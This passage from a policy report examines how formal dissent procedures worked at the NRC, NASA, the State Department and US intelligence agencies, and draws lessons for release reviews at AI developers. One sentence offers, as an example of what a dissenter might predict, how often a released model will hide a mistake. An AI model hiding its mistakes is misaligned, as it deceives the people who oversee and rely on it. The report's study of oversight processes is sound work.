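The agency's own evidence suggests that it did not. In January 2018, the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisal against staff who raised concerns or differing views. Its author, Renee Pedersen, had managed both channels for many years and retired that month (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Dave Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had requested the study, and the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* is dated 27 June 2018.

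The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* cites the study as evidence that using the NRC's channel has negative consequences, and reports that "every single respondent" felt they had experienced some. People who feel badly treated may be more willing to take part in a study of reprisal. A respondent's feeling does not prove that a manager meant to punish them, but it matters a good deal to the decision to speak up.

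In a survey from a few years earlier, 69% of the NRC's workforce were willing to use the channels, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*, an August 2015 post. The post compares this with Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where workers found serious damage to the reactor in 2002. The NRC kept the plant shut until spring 2004, for the last few months because its owner had not done enough to restore a proper safety culture. When an outside firm surveyed the plant's workforce, 70% felt free to raise concerns with management. The NRC's staff were thus about as willing to speak up as the staff of a plant whose safety culture the NRC had found inadequate. The comparison is a little unfair to the NRC, because filing a formal dissent takes more nerve than telling a manager about a problem.

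The effect of a 69% willingness rate on safety depends on how many people know about each problem. If three people know, and each independently has a 69% chance of being willing to object, there is a 97% chance that at least one will be. The true figure is probably lower, because people under the same manager hear the same stories, so their willingness is unlikely to be independent. If only one specialist knows, nearly a third of such problems could stay hidden. At an AI developer, only the one or two people who ran a particular test may have the evidence of a fault.

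Two watchdog groups reached similar conclusions. The Better Government Association warned in a December 2017 report that NRC employees did not feel comfortable raising concerns, according to Utility Dive. The Project On Government Oversight (2020) reviewed formal dissent channels at six federal agencies and found that many employees called them a waste of time and still feared retaliation.

The NRC did respond to its critics. The Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that management define its expectations for the process and explain them clearly to staff. A later NRC project collected complaints and suggestions about the channels and drew up changes to address the most common ones. The agency revised both directives partly in response to that project, the 2018 study and the Inspector General's surveys of safety culture. Among other things, it moved responsibility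 for a non-concurrence to the executive above the document's signer, so the signer no longer controls the reply.

Both directives forbid reprisal by colleagues or managers, and say that nobody should suffer for delaying a document. The non-concurrence directive lists seven places where an employee can complain, from their supervisor to an outside federal office. One is a grievance procedure under the union's agreement with the agency. In August 2025, the NRC (2025) removed references to that agreement from the directive that governs its system of directives, citing an executive order that excludes some agencies from federal labour relations programmes. If the agreement no longer protects NRC staff, they can no longer use that procedure.

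These protections are limited because the procedure draws attention to the dissenter. The supervisor comments on the form, everyone on the signature list receives it, and they can all see that the document is late. A rule can stop a manager from citing the delay in an appraisal, but it does much less to protect the dissenter's reputation.

A reply could in principle make up for some of this. In the simple model from the start of the report, an employee who faces a retaliation cost of 2 stays silent when standing aside has a 10% chance of changing the decision, but speaks once the chance passes 15%. A duty to reply would therefore get frightened employees to speak if it made managers change their minds often enough. If managers only explain their original decisions more fully, the chance stays the same and the employee stays silent.

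The duty to reply did produce a file containing both the objection and management's answer, which the Federal Reserve's dissents lack. Outsiders can ask for that file. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter of 18 September to the NRC from Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior minority members for energy spending in the House and the Senate. The NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order, including its limits on radiation exposure. Kaptur and Murray gave it 15 days to hand over every non-concurrence and Differing Professional Opinion about those changes, with management's response to each. A manager who expects such a request has a reason to answer carefully. The employee who wrote the objection may not welcome the request, having perhaps chosen to keep the objection internal.

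## NASA: launching over a recorded "no-go"

The NRC could often spend months on an objection, but NASA usually has to deal with one before a launch date. Before each shuttle flight, managers and specialists held a *flight readiness review* to go through unsolved problems and each say "go" or "no-go". This meeting closely resembles a release review, because the agency had a target date, politicians or contractors wanted it to meet that date, and each specialist had only part of the evidence.

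### The photographs nobody took

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers could see the impact on film but not the damage, and they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three requests for such images, all unsuccessful. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

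The board found that the engineers' concerns never reached mission managers in a form that made them act. Some of the requests went through informal contacts. When the chair of the mission management team asked who needed the pictures, she found nobody with a formal requirement for them, and the matter ended there. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, and later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

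The engineers were also in a similar position to the employees Detert and Edmondson studied. Managers expected them to prove that the wing was unsafe, which they could not do without photographs. Normally, somebody would have had to prove that it was safe. The board thought managers missed the concerns partly because they did not ask or listen, and not only because engineers were timid. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights that came home safely, and managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

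The management scholar Michael Roberto studied the accident with Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls their argument that organisations and their leaders sometimes actively play down ambiguous threats. NASA's safety office concedes in *Dissenting Opinions*, an introduction to training on the subject, that some accidents followed technically sound objections that decision-makers never heard.

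### Agree, support or appeal

NASA now has a written procedure for such objections, in a version of its rules for spaceflight projects, NPR 7120.5F, that took effect in December 2024 (NASA, 2024). A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a *Formal Dissent*, which is for disagreements that the dissenter thinks are important enough to need a prompt decision from higher management.

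If there is time, the dissenter and the person they disagree with write up the dispute together. They list the facts they agree on, the reasons for each position and their recommendations, and both sides approve the text. They then send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an emergency, they can present the dispute aloud and write it up afterwards. Management must record its decision and send it to the dissenter, who can appeal all the way to the Administrator, the head of NASA. The joint write-up is a good idea because it shows whether the two sides disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

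Unlike a non-concurrence at the NRC, a Formal Dissent does not necessarily delay anything. The rules ask people to settle disputes before the project acts "whenever possible", but a project manager in dispute with one of NASA's *technical authorities* may proceed "at risk" while the dispute is escalated, provided that the next level of management knows. Technical authorities are specialists in engineering, safety or health. NASA funds them separately from the project, so the manager they may have to contradict does not control their funding.

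NASA's three choices do not match the consensus grades very well:

| Choice at NASA | Closest consensus grade | On record? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agreement | Nothing to record |
| Disagree but fully support the decision | Reservation | The procedure does not require it |
| Disagree and raise a Formal Dissent | None; it is an appeal | Yes, with management's decision |

NASA's procedure has no stand-aside option. People who think a decision is wrong, but not wrong enough to appeal, are expected to support it, and the procedure does not require anyone to record their disagreement. They may also hesitate to raise a Formal Dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which uses an earlier name for the Formal Dissent, warns staff that raising one is "a big deal".

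Some of NASA's training material leaves out the middle choice altogether. An older set of slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, offers the same three choices as the rules. But *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), from a seminar at the Goddard Space Flight Center, offers only two: "agree", for people willing to support the decision, and "disagree", for people who are not. An engineer with serious doubts who will still do the work would count as agreeing.

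### Two signatures on a launch certificate

In June 2006, before the procedure had its present form, two senior officials found a way to stand aside. NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for STS-121, the second mission since the loss of Columbia, and foam was again the problem. According to *STS-121 Crew To Fly July 1*, the fuel tank had about 34 foam-covered *ice/frost ramps*. These ramps insulated brackets that held a cable tray and a pressurisation line.

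Engineers believed that no ramp would shed a piece heavier than 0.2 pounds (about 90 grams). But Spaceflight Now reported that they could not prove it, because the foam had cracks underneath and nobody could explain why larger pieces had not already come off. NASA started to redesign the ramps and briefly considered changing Discovery's tank before the flight. Then a large chunk of a redesigned ramp blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little foam under similar conditions. Senior managers sent the tank to the launch site with the old ramps.

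The two-day flight readiness review ended on 17 June. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both said "no-go". A combined group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres had also called the risk unacceptable and warned that "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program", according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). Michael Griffin, the Administrator, cleared the launch anyway. Spaceflight Now reported that it would be the first shuttle flight with a system that NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

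Senior managers then had to sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness. O'Connor and Scolese signed it, but both crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote notes explaining why, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the shuttle, but that "for this mission" he had "no intention to appeal", because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor's note was similar.

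The certificate evidently had no space for this position, so the two men wrote it in by hand. In a briefing transcribed by SpaceRef, an official told reporters that they recommended against flying but "do not object to us flying". A guide to consensus decision-making could define standing aside in almost the same words.

Two days after the review, both men explained their reasons in a public statement published by NASA (2006). They said they believed the crew could return safely but thought NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could attempt repairs or wait on the station for another shuttle. The station could support nine people for more than 80 days, according to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*. O'Connor called putting nine people on the station "a real stress" and said they would still not be home.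 A rescue shuttle would presumably have had to launch with the same kind of ramps.

Griffin's reasoning began from the Bush administration's 2010 deadline for finishing the station and retiring the shuttle. Spaceflight Now reported him saying that finishing the station in time would mean taking "some programmatic risks", by which he meant risks to the shuttle and the programme rather than to the crew. William Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, said that the fix, new ramps, might be ready by the end of the year, so the dissenters' preferred course could have delayed the launch by about six months.

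The two sides seem to have agreed about most of the evidence and disagreed about whether the schedule justified risking a shuttle. O'Connor said he felt NASA's leaders had heard his concerns. An appeal would have had little chance of success, because it would have ended with Griffin, who had already listened to both sides and decided. In the simple model at the start of the report, this means that pressing the objection (p) was hardly more likely to change the decision than standing aside (q).

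Unlike an ordinary stand-aside, Scolese's note was conditional. He accepted the decision for one flight, and only because the crew could shelter on the station. If the station had become unable to shelter them, he would have lost his reason for not appealing. A tester at an AI developer could similarly write that a model is not ready, but that they will not appeal its release as long as the company can withdraw it within an hour.

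Discovery launched on 4 July, after bad weather had delayed it, and landed safely on 17 July.

### What a safe landing proves

O'Connor and Scolese had objected to a risk without predicting that the shuttle would be lost, so its safe return did not prove them wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, the dissenters had put the chance of losing Discovery at 1 in 20 and Griffin had put it at 1 in 100. The shuttle would return safely 95% of the time if the dissenters were right and 99% of the time if Griffin was. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should still give the dissenters' estimate a 49% chance of being right after one safe flight. Lowering that to 20% would take 34 safe flights in a row, and NASA flew only 20 more shuttle missions after STS-121.

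Columbia's managers had been too reassured by safe landings after earlier foam strikes. The amount of foam that came off the ramps was better evidence than the landing, because engineers could compare it with their 0.2-pound limit. An AI developer could ask anyone who stands aside what they expect to see after launch, such as how often the model will hide a mistake, and then check whether they were right. If nobody writes the prediction down, a first month without incidents will make the dissenter look foolish even if the danger was as large as they feared.

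### Starliner: nothing to dissent from

NASA had had a formal dissent procedure for years when Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first crewed flight in 2024. The agency updated the procedure in August 2020 and changed its name from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent", according to the change history in its governance handbook (NASA (2023) is the latest revision). The Starliner flight showed that such a procedure can leave many problems unsolved.

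Starliner took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024, on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. As it approached, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. It docked only after four of them recovered. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer working out whether the astronauts could safely come home in it.

NASA's leaders had Columbia in mind. Russ DeLoach, the agency's safety chief, told reporters in August that he was "very hyper-focused" on combating organisational silence. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* reported rumours of formal dissents, but officials said there was nothing to dissent from because no consensus yet existed on what to do. On 24 August, NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, a decision officials called unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, acknowledged some tension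 but said it had not been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

Investigators later interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, and NASA published their 312-page report in February 2026. One interviewee remembered "yelling in meetings", and another described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in", according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. They and Stich may have had different meetings in mind. But an outsider who knew only that the final decision was unanimous would not have known what happened before it.

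The passages Roberto reproduces from the report describe futility more than fear. Leaders of the commercial crew programme and Boeing kept conveying that they were ready to accept the risk and undock. Staff thought the leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and the investigators concluded that this perception led people to stay silent. One interviewee recalled, "People said, 'Why bother?'" Another compared arguing the opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill".

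Staff from the station programme, flight operations and the technical authorities felt that the programme undervalued or ignored their views. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, interviewees also complained of selective data, and of people dismissing questions as "too detailed" or "out of scope" without making sure anyone dealt with them. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. Columbia's engineers had been in the same position 21 years earlier.

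Such interviews cannot show how common these feelings were, and people who had a miserable summer may mostly remember the worst parts. The cautious side also prevailed. The investigators wrote that it took "governance intervention" to get further data analysis before the decision about the crew. This suggests that specialists outside the programme had enough standing to slow the programme down, even though they felt ignored. Relations improved after Boeing replaced some key people and senior leaders recognised that they should have done more to keep the debate respectful.

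The empty capsule landed safely in September. As with STS-121, the safe landing does not show who was right. One of the capsule's thrusters failed on the way down, and according to the investigators, a crew would have died if the remaining backup had failed too.

Officials' reply that there was nothing yet to dissent from shows a weakness in any option tied to a formal decision. NASA defines a Formal Dissent as disagreement with "a decision or action", although according to the Goddard slides, staff can start the process when a decision is impending. On Starliner, some people already thought in June or July that they could see which way their managers were leaning. By the time staff at an AI developer are asked at a release review whether they want to stand aside, they may have spent weeks watching executives promise a launch date, and may have stopped arguing.

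Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said that other parts of the agency had not agreed with the programme. The panel thought NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after docking, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. That would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation. Instead, the programme, which wanted the capsule to succeed, kept much of the control over the argument about whether it was safe.

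In 2026, NASA classified the Starliner flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, who had become Administrator in December 2025, acknowledged that the wish for two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

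### Artemis II: a hearing after the decision

Isaacman also inherited a dispute about Artemis II, a mission to take four astronauts around the Moon. Chunks of the Orion capsule's heat shield had broken off as it returned from an uncrewed test flight in 2022. NASA decided to use a nearly identical shield for the crew but bring the capsule back on a gentler path. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, expected some charred material to come off again, but less than before, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

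Two former astronauts with expertise in heat shields, Charles Camarda and Danny Olivas, had expressed concerns. Camarda had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, and Olivas had served on a NASA-commissioned review of the damage. In January 2026, Isaacman had NASA's engineers and the chair of the independent review meet them and other outside experts. He let two reporters sit in, and one of them described the arrangements in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*

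Isaacman began by saying he accepted the decision to fly, according to a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. He hoped access to the engineers would ease the critics' concerns. Camarda had expected a technical debate, but in his own account, *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he complains that the decision was already final and that he could not present his case.

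NASA's answer persuaded Olivas but not Camarda. Olivas's doubts eased when he saw how closely NASA's computer model matched the flight data and laboratory tests, according to TechSpot. He still called it "a deviant heat shield", KEYT reported, but thought NASA understood the risk well enough. Camarda called the model "simplistic" because it could predict when cracks would start but not the stresses that make them grow. The mission launched on 1 April 2026.

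NASA gave the critics more than the NRC's duty to reply would require by letting them question the engineers and look at the data. Olivas's change of mind shows that a detailed answer can win over an objector, as it sometimes did among the Quakers Sheeran studied. But by then the critics could not change the decision. Isaacman was open about that at the meeting, which makes it better than the pseudo voice de Vries studied. Telling Camarda beforehand would have been better still. The episode is weak evidence about NASA's internal procedure, because Camarda had left the agency and did not depend on it for promotion. It cannot show whether engineers inside NASA had the same doubts and kept quiet.

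### More objections, or better handling?

Public evidence does not show whether the procedure has brought out more objections. In a 2020 memo, NASA told each of its centres to keep a list of Formal Dissents, with their status and the level of management they had reached. The agency should therefore be able to count them, but no published total is known. Showing an increase would also require a figure from before Columbia.

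There is more reason to think that NASA handles some objections better. In 2003 Rocha never sent his email, whereas in 2006 the Administrator heard the case against launching, overruled it and explained why. But part of the difference comes from the people and circumstances involved. Everybody in 2006 knew that foam could destroy a shuttle, so the worry was easy to take seriously. O'Connor and Scolese also ran safety and engineering for the whole agency, and judging whether a shuttle should fly was part of their job, so saying "no-go" did not make them troublemakers. The propulsion engineers are better evidence of a change, because their objection reached the review even though they were further down the hierarchy. They were, however, protected by speaking as a group.

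Starliner is evidence against a broader improvement at NASA. Staff had a written procedure for dissent, a right of appeal to the top of the agency and a safety chief who talked publicly about people staying silent, yet some still concluded that there was no point in speaking up. NASA seems to have become better at hearing specialists whose job is to object, but objecting doesn't seem to have become much easier for anyone else. NASA probably cannot tell how many of the others disagreed but went along with the decision, because its procedure does not ask them to put that in writing.

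## Dissent on paper that changed little: diplomats and the 2002 Iraq estimate

NASA has no form for people who think a decision is wrong but will not appeal it. American diplomats can write to the Secretary of State through the State Department's Dissent Channel to say that a policy is mistaken, and they must get a reply. Intelligence agencies can record a disagreement in a joint assessment. Some of these dissents were right about important matters, but few changed a major decision.

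### How the Dissent Channel works

The channel grew out of the Vietnam War. In 1970, a group of diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and the letter leaked. President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them, but it did not. Berndt and Holzer report in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that in February 1971 the department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement. The first instructions for submitting one, issued that November, did not require anyone to act on it. The chair of the Open Forum, a staff association that brings alternative views into policy debates, objected. In April 1972, the department put its Policy Planning Staff, which works for the Secretary, in charge of distributing and answering the statements.

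The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, allowed US citizens employed by the department or a few related agencies to send dissent messages, but not contractors, retirees or foreign staff. They needed nobody's approval, and an ambassador who received a message had to forward it promptly, even if they disagreed with it. Policy Planning had to give copies to the Secretary and four others at once and acknowledge the message within two working days. It normally had to send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, and the chair of the Open Forum had to clear that reply.

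The manual also banned reprisals. Supervisors could not mention a dissent unfavourably in a performance report, and anyone who revealed an author's identity to unauthorised people faced discipline. The department's Inspector General investigated complaints.

Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures, these rules did not require anyone to investigate the objection or decide who was right. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* classes the channel as a way to report dissent rather than resolve it. The rules also made the channel a last resort, reserved for views that staff could not get across by normal means. Standing aside would be more ordinary in a release review that asked everyone for their position.

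### Few messages, and some punished authors

Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The highest total was 33, in 1977. Bird (1984), in *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, gives 28 for that year and only five for 1983. The peak came under President Carter, whose administration, by general agreement, made dissent more respectable. But Arthur Purcell, a labour specialist posted to Melbourne, sent as many as a dozen of that year's messages, more than a third of the total. An AI developer that counted stand-asides would therefore also need to count how many different people made them.

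Purcell used the channel because his embassy would not forward his reports on Australian trade unions. He then received the lowest performance rating of his career, and a new ambassador asked Washington to transfer him. He retired at the end of 1977. The next year, a grievance board ruled that his superiors had penalised him for using the channel, and it ordered the department to remove the ratings from his file. It declined to reprimand the two ambassadors involved because they were political appointees and had no personnel files.

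In the 1990s, Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, broke the ban on reprisal by retaliating against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin. The Inspector General confirmed the retaliation, and the Secretary of State reprimanded her, but she kept her job.

Most dissenters probably have more to fear from damage to their reputation. The foreign service dismisses people who aren't promoted within a set time, and promotion depends on assignments that colleagues help decide. Joseph Cassidy, a former diplomat, told the Project On Government Oversight that he had advised a colleague not to use the channel unless "this is the issue of her career". Some dissenters suffer no harm. As of 2020, the two most recent known formal complaints of retaliation dated from 2014 and 2015, and the Inspector General substantiated neither.

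### Replies without reconsideration

In 1974, Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's Cyprus office, objected to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's policy on the island. According to Bird, he lost the post within days and waited five months for a reply that only acknowledged receipt. Early the next year, a diplomat in the United Arab Emirates objected to restoring full relations with Sudan and got what his ambassador called a "typically mealy-mouthed response". Several former staff told the Project On Government Oversight that more recent replies may just restate existing policy.

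Cassidy had a similar experience when he challenged the American embassy's political strategy in Iraq, about five years after the invasion. He remembers hearing that his message had come up at a National Security Council meeting, but doesn't remember receiving a formal reply. Much later, Policy Planning staff told him informally that it had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". His readers seem to have taken the argument seriously but treated the decision as already made.

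Some replies also come too late to matter. A diplomat in Poland warned that the government was about to impose martial law, which it did before the department answered.

The department had tried to prevent empty replies by giving the Open Forum's chair a say in them. In 1983 the chair, John Reinertson, thought the reply to a dissent on Polish sanctions was inadequate and wrote directly to the Secretary. The officials who wrote the replies thought he was interfering. An assistant to the head of Policy Planning complained to Bird that Reinertson had started commenting on "substantive policy matters", but nobody can judge whether a reply answers an objection without considering the substance.

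A desk officer told Bird that dissents have little effect because busy officials in Washington often don't read cables from embassies, though they do respond to an internal memo that "requires a policy-maker to check a yes or no box". Policy Planning can answer a dissent without anyone making a decision. An AI developer could avoid this by requiring whoever approves a release to accept or reject each recorded dissent and sign the answer.

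### Readers without the authority to act

Even a Secretary of State who agrees with a dissent may be unable to act on it. In 2016, 51 officials signed a memo calling for American military strikes against the Syrian government, and the memo leaked. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the officials to discuss their concerns, and news reports suggested he had some sympathy for their case. But only President Obama could order the strikes, and he did not adopt the proposal.

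In early 2017, more than a thousand employees signed a memo against President Trump's first ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries. This memo leaked too. The ban was again a presidential decision, and this time the White House responded with hostility. Its press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go". Several senators complained to Secretary of State Rex Tillerson that this looked like a veiled threat. Bethany Milton, the memo's main author, later said she never felt that anyone had retaliated against her, but that she knew one person who she believed had suffered for it and had quietly retired.

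Unlike a single message, a thousand signatures show how widely staff share an objection. They also give each signer some protection. But a memo that a thousand people have seen is likely to leak, and politicians may then treat it as a campaign against them instead of as advice.

The Kabul cable of July 2021 was different, because Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, had some power to act on it. Staff at the American embassy warned through the channel that the Afghan government might soon collapse, and the Taliban took Kabul in mid-August. A reply at the manual's shorter limit of 30 working days would have come in late August. Blinken told senators that year that he placed great value on the channel and had "factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions". That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, because the department keeps recent dissents and its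 replies secret.

The head of testing at an AI developer might likewise receive an objection to a launch date that only the chief executive could change. A thoughtful reply from the head of testing would not show that the chief executive had heard the objection.

### Is the channel a safety valve?

In 1984, a working group within the Open Forum said many staff saw the channel as "merely a management tool for letting the system vent bottled-up pressures". On this view, writing a dissent makes diplomats feel they have done their duty but does not change the policy.

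The channel's origins partly support this. When the department set it up, William Macomber, a senior official, said that the right of dissent was very important but that "we want to keep it in the house". The Foreign Service Journal (2011) accuses the Nixon administration of distorting the channel in public by presenting it as a way for ordinary diplomats to gain influence over policy. The State Department still tells prospective recruits that staff must defend policy in public whatever their reservations, though they can dissent internally and may consider resigning if they cannot defend a policy.

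Boyatt's dissent on Cyprus shows how the channel can keep an objection internal. He decided not to give his memo to Congress or the press because he thought a leak would turn managers against later dissenters. After retiring, he wrote that he had been "haunted by that decision since". His decision resembles substitution, although he may have kept quiet in public even without the channel. When a House committee demanded the memo in 1975, Kissinger persuaded it to accept a mixture of documents instead. According to Boyatt, officials disguised his text by cutting it up and mixing it with other material. The full memo took more than 30 years to come out, after a lawsuit.

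On the other hand, some messages did have an effect:

- The authorities put up warning signs on a dangerous stretch of the Pan-American Highway after a diplomat in Panama used the channel to suggest it.
- A diplomat in Geneva objected in 1984 to a rule against voting for any new United Nations spending. After senior officials had considered the matter twice, they kept the rule but let the ambassador to the UN make exceptions.
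- During the Carter administration, junior diplomats argued against letting the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's UN seat. They briefly persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, until officials from the department's Asia bureau changed his mind back.
- In 2013, David Holmes criticised the way the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan between offices. According to the citation for an award he received, his dissent led its leaders to rethink the arrangement.

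Berndt and Holzer go further, arguing that dissents often inform policy discussions, shift timetables or affect how leaders approach the same problem years later. They are well placed to know, since Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, but they also have reasons to think well of it. The recent examples they have in mind are still classified.

These successes mostly concern matters that the department could settle itself with little political difficulty. The safety-valve argument is more convincing for a president's main policies, where dissenters have rarely won anything. But the channel has often failed to keep dissent inside the department, as the leaks of 2016 and 2017 show. The argument also assumes that a memo replaces some other form of protest, which is not true for an author who would otherwise have stayed silent.

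### The channel in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, more than 700 diplomats and civil servants signed a dissent cable asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most of the country's foreign aid. Some signed anonymously, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. By then the government had put thousands of the agency's staff on leave and ended ten thousand contracts and grants, so the dismantling had largely happened before they objected.

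The ten authors later won an award for constructive dissent from the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union. The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026), which the association publishes, credits the cable with prompting inquiries in Congress. One author, Andrea Capellán, said that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the cable existed. Another, Eric Burkett, was proud to have taken a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". In the simple model at the start of the report, people like Burkett place a high value, *r*, on being on record, and may object even when they have almost no chance of changing the decision.

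In a part revised in November 2025, the State Department's manual (2025) still says that embassy staff may use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". But the American Foreign Service Association's *At the Breaking Point* (2025) reports that the department had introduced a rating of each employee's "fidelity" to the administration. Of the more than 2,100 diplomats who answered the union's survey, 77% called this a major or moderate concern. A supervisor could also use the rating to get around the old rule on performance reports, by giving a dissenter a low mark for fidelity without mentioning the dissent.

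The union repeated the survey in 2026 and received 1,061 replies. According to a summary by The Steady State and Cekuta (2026) in *America's Diplomats*, 71% worried that somebody was monitoring their activities or communications, and some described pressure to make reports from abroad fit Washington's political views. In October, The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, asked the department's acting Inspector General to investigate news reports that officials had asked diplomats seeking promotion how they had voted. The department has denied those reports.

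This evidence comes from a union and a campaign group, both in dispute with the administration, and unhappy diplomats may have been more willing to answer the surveys. The union itself cautions that worry about monitoring does not prove that it happened. There is no published count of dissents for these years, so it is unclear whether staff have stopped using the channel. Still, diplomats deciding whether to sign a dissent have to guess at the risk, and in 2026 the manual's wording probably did little to reassure them.

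### The Iraq estimate and its public version

Diplomats who use the Dissent Channel object to a policy in a separate message. A National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, includes dissents in the same document as the majority's view, so anyone who reads the whole estimate will see both.

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of the country's weapons programmes. The majority judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's best experts on nuclear technology, accepted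 the majority's conclusion but thought, as INR did, that the tubes were for conventional rockets.

Both were right about the tubes. In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the information available at the time indicated the tubes were meant for rockets. It also agreed with INR that the intelligence had not made a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Over the year before the report, committee staff had interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages of documents beyond the agencies' first submission.

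The public, however, had read a different document. The CIA published an unclassified white paper in the same month as the estimate, and an article archived by the Global Policy Forum compares the two texts:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department "assesses that the tubes probably are not part of" the nuclear programme | Most specialists think the tubes are for the nuclear programme, "but some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons |
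| Drones for delivering lethal agents | Records a disagreement about whether Iraq was developing them | Records no disagreement |

The white paper did mention that "some" disagreed about the tubes, but readers could not tell that this group included the government's leading nuclear experts. Without the names, the dispute looked like a vote that the majority had won. An equivalent at an AI developer would be a summary that said "some reviewers had concerns" when the only person who had run the relevant test thought the model was unsafe. According to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents, the paper also dropped caveats and cautious wording. Readers would therefore have thought the majority more confident than it was.

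Another dissent, INR's doubt about reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, disappeared more gradually. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* says some later documents left it out, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration. George Tenet, the CIA's director, had already told Congress and the White House that his own agency doubted the reports. President Bush nevertheless repeated the claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address. The Senate committee criticised Tenet for not checking the speech himself and for repeatedly leaving out other agencies' dissents, according to The Independent.

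A dissent can disappear in this way without anyone suppressing it. An official who shortens a document will naturally keep the conclusion and cut the qualifications, and the next official works from the shorter version. But the omissions in 2002 all made the case against Iraq look stronger while the administration was seeking support for a war, so they may have been deliberate.

It is uncertain how much difference the missing dissents would have made. Members of Congress had access to the classified text, which included the Energy Department's view, and still authorised the war. The agencies were also wrong about chemical and biological weapons, but they largely agreed that Iraq had them, so recorded dissent could not have warned readers of that mistake.

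In 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for ensuring that policymakers learn of differences in analytic judgement. The law did not require the agencies to disclose these differences publicly, but later summaries sometimes did. In 2007, the agencies published the main judgements of an estimate on Iran, which concluded with high confidence that the country had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. The same paragraph stated that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the estimates, had only moderate confidence that this meant a halt to the entire weapons programme.

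## What AI developers and the law already provide

AI developers already give staff several ways to raise safety concerns, and since January 2026 California law has required the largest developers to provide one. Most of these channels are for reporting a danger or a broken rule. Staff who have seen the same evidence as their colleagues but think a model isn't ready have fewer options. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish the most about their channels.

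### Anthropic's internal feedback

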